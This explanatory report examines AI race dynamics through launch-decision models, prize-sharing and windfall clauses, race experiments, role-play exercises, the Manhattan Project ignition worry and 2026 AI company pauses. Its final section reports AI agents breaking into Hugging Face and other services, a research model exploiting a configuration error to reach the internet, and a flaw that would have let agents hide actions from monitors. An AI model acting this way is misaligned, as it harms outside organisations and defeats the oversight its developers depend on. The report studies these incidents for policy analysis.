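| 30% | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 40% | never launches yet | 43% |
| 50% | never launches yet | 48% |

The loser's share of the prize matters a great deal when the rival is equally careful. Once it passes about 34%, the player would rather lose than launch, however suspicious it is. The share matters much less when the rival is careless, and even a player that would get half the prize for losing is ready to launch at 48%. That player hurries mainly because it fears the rival will cause an accident, which would make its half worthless.

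Giving the loser a share of the winner's prize reduces the urge to launch first because it makes winning less attractive as well as losing less painful. A share of about 34% would remove that urge. If the winner instead kept the whole prize and the loser kept its own security and prosperity, these would have to be worth about 69% of the prize to have the same effect.

### The case that the first mover wins for good

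Bostrom argues that S is tiny because a superintelligence could act before anyone caught up. According to a 2020 blog summary of his book *Superintelligence*, a lead of months is enough for the first system to deal with its potential competitors and set up a "singleton", a single power that nobody can challenge.

Aschenbrenner makes the same claim about countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He expects the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. Routes to such an advantage include new weapons and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

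Self-improvement makes a lead of a few months seem long enough to be decisive. Suppose two developers are six months apart, and an AI that can do its own research makes progress ten times faster. By the time the follower has such an AI, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, but it is still six months behind, and those six months now contain five years' worth of progress. A gap that large could make two otherwise similar armies very different. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects the race between AI companies to be decided by who builds the best self-improvement loop.

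The illustration assumes that the speed-up lasts, that the leader keeps its methods secret, and that the change of pace is sudden. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a more gradual change could be enough to give a leader a decisive advantage. By "soft takeoff" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, offered an improved version, and advised against including the original post in a collection of the year's best.

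### The case that a rival stays close

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether any single step in AI capability would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a series of capability levels. A system at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. A lasting victory would then require a very large lead, which they see several reasons to think is hard to build.

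One reason to doubt that coming second is so bad is that technology turns into power slowly. Work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed slowly enough that a more capable AI might not get enough robots into factories in time to build them.

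Catching up also takes fewer resources than leading. Each further gain takes the leader more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can "distil" the leader's model by training its own on that model's answers. A follower can also steal the model outright. People in the field generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 withstands the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states, and a company cannot reach level 4 or 5 in a few months. A thief still needs chips to run and improve the model, so theft helps countries with large computing industries most.

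Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion might leave nobody in control of the winning system, in which case nobody holds the advantage. This is a reason to doubt that winning is worth much, but it doesn't make coming second any better, because it makes the rival's victory less likely only by making a shared catastrophe more likely.

They consider none of these points conclusive and adjust their payoffs only modestly. In the prisoner's dilemma that opened the first section, a player that races alone now gets 3 instead of 4, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than waiting. Against a patient rival, a player gets 3 either way, and against a racer it gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. In this table, doubts about a decisive advantage therefore can't justify waiting without the paper's other arguments, above all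 that racing provokes the rival to race.

For a nuclear state, coming second would also cost less if Fearon is right that AI could not reliably disarm it.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years only the United States had the bomb, but it didn't dominate the world. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and went on to build a bomb modelled on an American design that its spies had obtained.

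The American nuclear monopoly was not decisive partly because the United States had few bombs. It had only about a dozen in 1947, and the stockpile passed 100 only towards the end of the monopoly. The Soviet Union had just survived a war in which it lost more than 20 million people, so destroying a few of its cities might not have defeated it. American leaders also chose not to attack, so nobody knows whether a ruthless government could have made the monopoly decisive. The Soviet share of the postwar world came partly from American restraint, which Stalin could not have counted on in 1945.

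The episode is better evidence about theft and slow production than about self-improvement. Atomic bombs don't design better bombs, so the American lead didn't compound. But it shows that a first mover can hold an overwhelming weapon for years without finding a way, or the will, to turn it into permanent control.

### How far behind is second place now?

Leading AI companies have rarely stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index of model capabilities for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

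The gap between countries is wider. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. Estimates of where the gap is heading conflict:

| Source | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* | performance gap between the two countries | fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months |
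| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) | performance gap, October 2026 | about 3%, "the lowest on record" |
| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | time lag, November 2026 | may grow to as much as nine months |
| Epoch AI | time lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, behind closed ones | four months on average since January 2026 |

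The 3% can't be a record low in a series that had already reached 2%, so the two percentages must come from different measures. China Daily is also a state-owned newspaper. Even a lag in months depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the lag comes out too long or too short if a follower's model is matched to the nearest earlier leader just above or just below it. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trends.

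Being only slightly behind in capability doesn't guarantee a large share of the benefits. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Some of the difference is because the Chinese companies give models away, and a government might care more about having the capability than about the income.

These figures describe a period in which people did most of the research, and they cover only models that outsiders could test. A leader whose system improves itself could pull away after years of short leads. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, a prediction that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes. The short leads since then count against the prediction but don't refute it, because it is about later generations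 of models.

The launch decision depends on the share a government expects, and that expectation may not match the figures. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* she argues that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. An official who believes that any loss of the lead would be fatal is assuming S = 0, whatever the true value is.

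### Sharing the prize on purpose

If the natural value of S is too low, rivals could agree to raise it. Tan works out how large the share must be for players not to launch before a planner who counted both of their losses would:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the running example this share is 4/9, or about 44%. At D = 40 it is 47%, and it approaches one half as D grows. When the share is exactly 4/9 in the running example, the preemption, survival and social thresholds from his model all equal 11.25. Any prize large enough to make a player launch rather than be beaten is then also large enough to cover its expected losses.

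The 44% is higher than the 34% that was enough in the table because it has to work for larger prizes too. With a prize of 8, for example, the loser needs about 42%. If the prize is above 11.25, a player expects to gain by launching even after sharing, and so does the planner.

Tan advises setting the share above S*, because nobody can observe D or π and he considers the losses from delay finite and recoverable. Bostrom would object that some of these losses are permanent, because people die while waiting for better medicine. Another drawback of an equal split is that it may delay even a safe launch, because each player would prefer the other to bear the cost of launching. The delay would be short if that cost is small compared with the prize.

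Sharing the prize could also make the last stage of a race more stable. Tan worries that monitoring, which steadies both sides while neither is close to launching, would eventually let a lagging player see that its rival was about to launch. The laggard might then launch an unsafe system in self-defence. It would have less reason to if it expected a good share of the prize. But Tan's formula assumes that the two systems are equally safe. If the laggard thinks the leader is careless, the table's right-hand column applies instead.

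### Pledging the winnings to good causes

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly as a matter of fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it would also make a race safer. The money goes to good causes rather than to the loser, who benefits only as far as they care about those causes.

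They add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that give up safety for speed. The clause makes the runner-up less keen to overtake, so the leader can afford more safety. Take a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that both firms value a donation at 80% of what they would get from keeping the same money. Applying the paper's formulas gives these payoffs, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything:

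| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 74% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging to give away 74% of the prize, the smallest share that makes the race completely safe. The pledge nearly triples its expected payoff, because without it the race would probably end in disaster.

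Firms can also sign the pledge before they know who is ahead. In a fairly mild race between two firms, with a 23% chance of disaster, each gains by pledging to donate the whole prize as long as it thinks the donations are no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. In more dangerous races, firms can gain from the pledge even if they like the good causes less. When the chance of disaster is 67%, the limit rises to 83%.

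The clause has limits even if everyone honors it. A leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe gains nothing by signing and may lose. Bova and colleagues also suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout could block it. They assume that firms can divide the prize, which fits profits much better than military superiority.

### A promise the winner could break

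A winner strong enough to make losing unbearable would also be strong enough to ignore its promise to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their model shows that firms rarely want to leave the clause in the middle of the race, when each still needs the others to be calm, but not that the winner would pay afterwards, when it no longer needs anything from them. They reply that firms gain so much from a credible clause that they have a strong incentive to make it credible, but that incentive doesn't guarantee that they can.

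The clause is weaker if the winner might not share the prize. Suppose that both players in the running example promise the loser half. A player that would keep its own promise prefers being beaten to launching if it thinks the rival is at least 38% likely to share, which is a modest amount of trust. But a player that intends to keep the whole prize would rather launch than be beaten, even if it were certain that the rival would share, because launching is worth −1.8 to it and coming second −2.4. The promise therefore restrains only players that mean to honour it, and their rivals can't tell which players those are.

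The objection is weaker when the advantage is less than decisive, because courts, trading partners and a rival's nuclear weapons could still make the winner pay. But in that case the loser already keeps something, so the clause is less necessary.

Handing over the share before the launch would avoid the problem. Tan wants developers to deposit money with an independent custodian before they launch and forfeit it if they launch without a safety certificate. Rival companies could hold large stakes in each other in advance, though a winner that could defy the courts could also refuse to recognise its shareholders. The only obvious equivalent for military power is for a government to give its rival a copy of the system. That would remove the fear of being dominated, but both governments would then be running a system that might not be safe.

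## How do people behave in experimental races and exercises?

Formal models can only assume how people behave, including whether a rival keeps its promise or panics. Researchers have tested some of those assumptions on strangers racing online for a few pounds, on players in role-playing exercises about advanced AI, and on groups of students trying to avert a disaster together. The online race had no shared catastrophe, and the students had no rival to beat. The role-playing exercises included both a rival and a shared catastrophe, but had no controls.

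### A race for two pounds

The first section described the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for that experiment and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

Each player in a pair ran a company in a technological race. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part.

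A winner that had cut corners could lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The last column of the table shows the risk for a winner that chose Unsafe at the average rate.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, from the second round on | Winner's risk of losing everything |
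|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no measurable difference. At 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 14p each, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose Safe. Players chose Unsafe modestly more often at 10%, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how the first players behaved.

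Risk tolerance didn't explain the players' choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units of the experiment's currency to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, the estimate is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to the last move may be pairs settling into a shared habit.

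The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took everything, though the results varied with the rules. Those experiments support the formal prediction that a competitor who is behind may gamble better than this one does.

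Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who held back was completely safe, even if a reckless rival won. Tan's cancellation effect therefore couldn't arise. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

### Forty-three races around a table

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams compete to develop "radically transformative" AI, meaning systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024, lasting almost 200 hours in total.

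Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent, and divides its research effort between projects. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens as a result. When a team deploys a transformative system, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

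Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies. At least 39 games included an expert on AI or its governance. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very worried about AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report frequencies in words:

| What the players did | How often |
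|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | almost always |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | in quite a few games |
| China used force against Taiwan, mainly over computing power | in around a third of the most recent games |
| Players used nuclear weapons | in a few games |
| Players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly | in a few games |
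| Someone secretly broke such an agreement | usually |
| A team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern | never |

The last row is the closest to a launch decision. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay, and no team took it. Players sometimes paused before anyone had reached general AI, and those games often ended better. Players were therefore more willing to stop building than to hold back a finished system, although in Bostrom's models a pause is most valuable after the system is finished.

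The players who launched may still have cared about safety. More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn, so a team that waited could expect a rival to launch almost immediately. The launch rule also favours launching when the rival's launch rate is that high, unless the system is very unsafe. But the companies had helped create this situation. For much of the game they told governments that AI safety mattered while directing their own research towards capabilities, then hurried to fill the gaps in safety near the end.

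Running the games led the organisers to think that a good ending often required an agreement to let the losing side keep its autonomy and values. Although they are committed to Western values, they also grew more accepting of China winning under such an agreement. This fits the argument that giving the loser a larger share reduces the pressure to launch. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also ask what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement.

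These are observations by the organisers, not controlled trials. The same three people helped to design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the paper, each listed the patterns he had noticed, and they then grouped the lists together. They deliberately made AI progress fast in the game to show players that change might come sooner than they expected. No group played without a rival or under different rules, so nobody can tell how much of the racing came from the players and how much from the game.

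The game's design may partly explain why no team delayed. Teams have victory conditions, and a team that waits might run out of time because the story ends soon after someone deploys transformative AI. Players also don't have to live with the consequences of deployment, as real governments would. But many of the players knew more about the risks than most politicians do, which makes their unanimity harder to dismiss.

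Katzke and Futerman use these games as evidence that a state falling behind would attack. In a passage about how China might respond, they quote the organisers' view that such a state "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks". About half the games took place in Britain, and most players came from Europe or the United States. Many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. The attacks in these games show what mostly Western players imagine a losing Chinese government would do. This is weak evidence about China, but it may be better evidence about what Western officials expect from it.

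### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied a catastrophe that people can avoid only by acting together. They divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Each chip also earned every member €0.05. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

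| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both the number and the loss uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students did not know how many chips would prevent the catastrophe, but not knowing how bad it would be did not harm cooperation. When they knew the number of chips, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 82% contributed less than they had pledged.

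A student's incentives explain the difference. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and each of the others has bought 15. A student who stops at 14 saves €1 and loses €15. If the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk of that loss by one percentage point. The chip is worth €0.20 to the student who buys it, €0.15 in avoided risk and €0.05 in earnings. Nobody has a selfish reason to pay €1 for it, although it is worth €2 to the group.

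The same calculation predicts that cooperation will fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), with ten groups for each of five ranges.

| Chips needed | Result | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the catastrophe | 98% |
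| 145 to 155 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | no group avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | no group avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | no group avoided it, and one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The figures for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 results, so the two papers probably share those groups. The collapse between a range of 10 chips and one of 20 still supports both the prediction and the idea of a trust dilemma. When everyone knew where the danger was, ten strangers with no binding agreement usually reached the better equilibrium.

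Nobody knows how much safety work a decisive AI would need. Suppose two developers' systems become safe once their combined safety work reaches a certain number of months. Each month of work lowers the payoff of the developer that does it by 1, and a failure lowers each developer's payoff by 20. If they know that the total needed is 20 months, a developer that skips its last month gains 1 and loses 20. If the total is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 35 months, skipping a month raises the risk of failure by only 1/30. The developer then gains 1 and loses an average of 0.67, although the two developers together lose 1.33. Each therefore does less safety work than both would like.

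Research that narrowed the range to between 15 and 25 months would restore the developers' reason to cooperate, because each developer would then lose 2 by skipping a month. They could also cooperate with the original range if the catastrophe were larger and each developer lost 40 instead of 20. Uncertainty about the danger is therefore less of an obstacle if developers count the deaths of everyone on Earth than if they count only their own future profits. The experiments can't show which they would count.

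The models in earlier sections describe a risk that falls gradually with each year of research, so no particular month is decisive, much as if the threshold could lie anywhere in a very wide range. An agreed limit such as the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would give developers a definite line to stay behind, but the real danger could begin before or after it. Even an uncertain threshold may help, though. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups in experiments cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

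The chip game may understate the risks of an AI race in two ways. Careful students could make up for a careless one by buying extra chips, but a careful developer can't make up for a rival that launches an unsafe system. A student who bought fewer chips also gained no advantage over the others, whereas a developer that cuts safety work may win the race.

### What a few pounds can show

The students could lose about €15 and the online players a few pounds, while a leader deciding whether to launch might be risking every life in the country. The experimental stakes are too small to show how often a government would cut corners, or whether a cautious leader would behave differently from a bold one. Barrett and Dannenberg found that risk aversion had no detectable effect, but their players had little to lose.

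Online players had two minutes for each decision and about 20 minutes for the whole session, while the people deciding on a launch would probably have weeks, as well as advisers and intelligence reports. They would also have to answer to investors, generals or voters, so more time wouldn't necessarily make them calmer. Nobody can practise an irreversible launch, but the students in the chip game played five practice rounds before playing for money.

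Comparisons within an experiment are more informative than the overall rate of caution, because only one thing changes between the groups. The strongest such finding is the collapse of cooperation in the chip game, because it happened where theory had predicted. But theory also predicted that students facing a wide range would buy no chips, and they bought about half of what the group was likely to need. They might not be as generous if the stakes were larger, particularly if giving meant falling behind a rival.

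Governments have behaved somewhat like the students in real climate negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries agreed to keep global warming below 2°C, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the countries' individual pledges were almost certain to miss that target. One possible reason is uncertainty about where dangerous warming begins, along with domestic politics and disputes over who should pay.

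## What have people done with a dangerous technology when they feared a rival?

The players in those experiments risked a few pounds or euros. Scientists and company heads have had to weigh the threat from a rival against a possible catastrophe in real decisions, and two episodes are well documented. One is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The other took place in 2026, when several AI companies held back systems they distrusted while their competitors kept releasing new ones.

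### A fire in the air

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One member, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the surrounding air and spread across the planet. The group had the same worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

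Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's physics research. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bomb unless calculations showed firmly that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

Compton preferred losing the race to Germany over accepting a small risk of a shared catastrophe. His reasoning had a gap, because a German bomb would have exploded in the same atmosphere. If the danger was real, American restraint alone would not have protected anyone, which is Tan's cancellation effect.

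The Germans had some idea of the danger too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. According to Speer, Hitler disliked the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star under his rule. The fire would have come from the air, not from a fault in one side's design, so proof that the air would ignite could have stopped both sides. An AI developer cannot offer such proof, because a fault in its own system is only weak evidence of a fault in its rival's.

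Hans Bethe, another member of the Berkeley group, soon found ignition extremely unlikely. Five atomic bombs had already exploded by the time Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared how fast fusion would heat a patch of air with how fast the patch would lose energy, mainly as radiation from its electrons. Even with very generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, the losses were always larger. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach. They added that the air might conceivably burn in some more complicated way and that more work was desirable.

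### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story, about three in a million, comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was higher than that, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, Bethe rejected the story and said ignition had never been a matter of probabilities because it was impossible. The 1946 report partly supports him, since it gives a safety margin and no odds. A margin of 1.6 can't be converted into three in a million, or any other probability, unless someone also estimates the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

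Weapons designers have miscalculated nuclear reactions before. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, two and a half times as much, because they had treated one form of lithium as inert.

Still, Compton's limit of three in a million shows how cautious a person can be about a risk to everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a risk of that size meant an expected 7,000 deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. Roussel and colleagues give a state that races to superintelligence a 15% risk, which is 50,000 times as high. If the alternative had been that nobody built a bomb, Compton's limit would have made sense only for someone who thought the end of the world was at least 300,000 times as bad as having the bomb was good.

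Some people still worried at the first test, on 16 July 1945, that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether it would and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in notes soon afterwards that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the air had caught fire.

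### The rival drops out

Fear of Germany started the American atomic bomb project. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. But in 1942 physicists told Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that a bomb was years away, and he gave the work only modest resources. The Americans didn't know this, and for more than two years they kept trying to build a bomb before Germany did, though Germany had largely stopped trying.

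The Americans learned in stages that Germany had no atomic bomb. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American intelligence mission called Alsos, read a leading German physicist's papers in newly captured Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Goudsmit wrote in *Alsos* (1947) that he told an army officer this was wonderful, since the Americans would no longer need to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

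Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he listed his colleagues' reasons for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to put off the moral debate until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that the laboratory never worked harder than in the months that followed. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

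By then the project had other purposes. Groves testified at the same hearing that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after he took charge in 1942. Rotblat remembered him saying much the same over dinner in March 1944. The United States had also spent most of the project's two billion dollars, and the war in the Pacific was still killing thousands of people a week.

Under the launch rule, a player gains by waiting only if research can still remove some risk. The project's leaders believed that the risk of igniting the air was already gone, so they had no safety reason to wait, even once Germany was no longer a rival. Their decision to continue may not show, then, that people who begin a race out of fear will finish it whatever happens to the rival.

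The remaining dangers came from how people would use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. In July, about 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging restraint, but President Truman probably never saw it.

The Manhattan Project therefore can't show what leaders would do if their own experts still thought a catastrophe was possible on launch day. The AI companies of 2026 are closer to that situation, since their heads say the danger is unresolved.

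### Promises that depend on rivals

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors joined in, and Hassabis added that it would need "international collaboration", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

A month later, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

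Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind and leaves less responsible ones in the lead. The person who led the rewrite defended it in an online post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the common impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

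OpenAI had already added a similar clause to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

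The clause makes most sense for misuse, because refusing to help with a cyberattack prevents little harm if anyone can already get that help from a rival's model. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second unsafe system can also escape and so adds to the danger, as in Gan's model.

The two companies' conditions also have different triggers. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's condition, as Semafor described it, depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, so it can release the company from pausing when a rival is close behind, even if no rival has done anything reckless. In most of the formal models, developers cut safety furthest in that situation.

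Anthropic has sometimes acted as if it had a duty to wait. In the month it rewrote its policy, it already had the first of its Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October reply to a critic in which Amodei listed this among nine costly decisions and wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The delay is consistent with the new policy, since Anthropic thought it was ahead at the time.

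thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI objected to a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". But in a later essay, Amodei conceded that a company can raise standards from second place, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence over safety by coming second than the remark implies, and it could be more patient.

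### After the Hugging Face attack

The holds became more frequent after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also broke into four other services. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

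OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A second finding had added to the pressure on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Many Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure computers.

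The company also began to monitor its most capable models much more closely, which takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Altman wrote that he expected confidence in safety "to increasingly set the pace of AI progress", as quoted by SmarterX. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, AFP reported. By then the company had classed Astra as critical, and it limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The August hold gave OpenAI time to work on safeguards, but it did not lead the company to rate the model as safer.

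Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests. At the end of August, the company wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

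Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access, after teams of OpenAI's own agents had tried to break out and the company had fixed the flaws they found. In an earlier review, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

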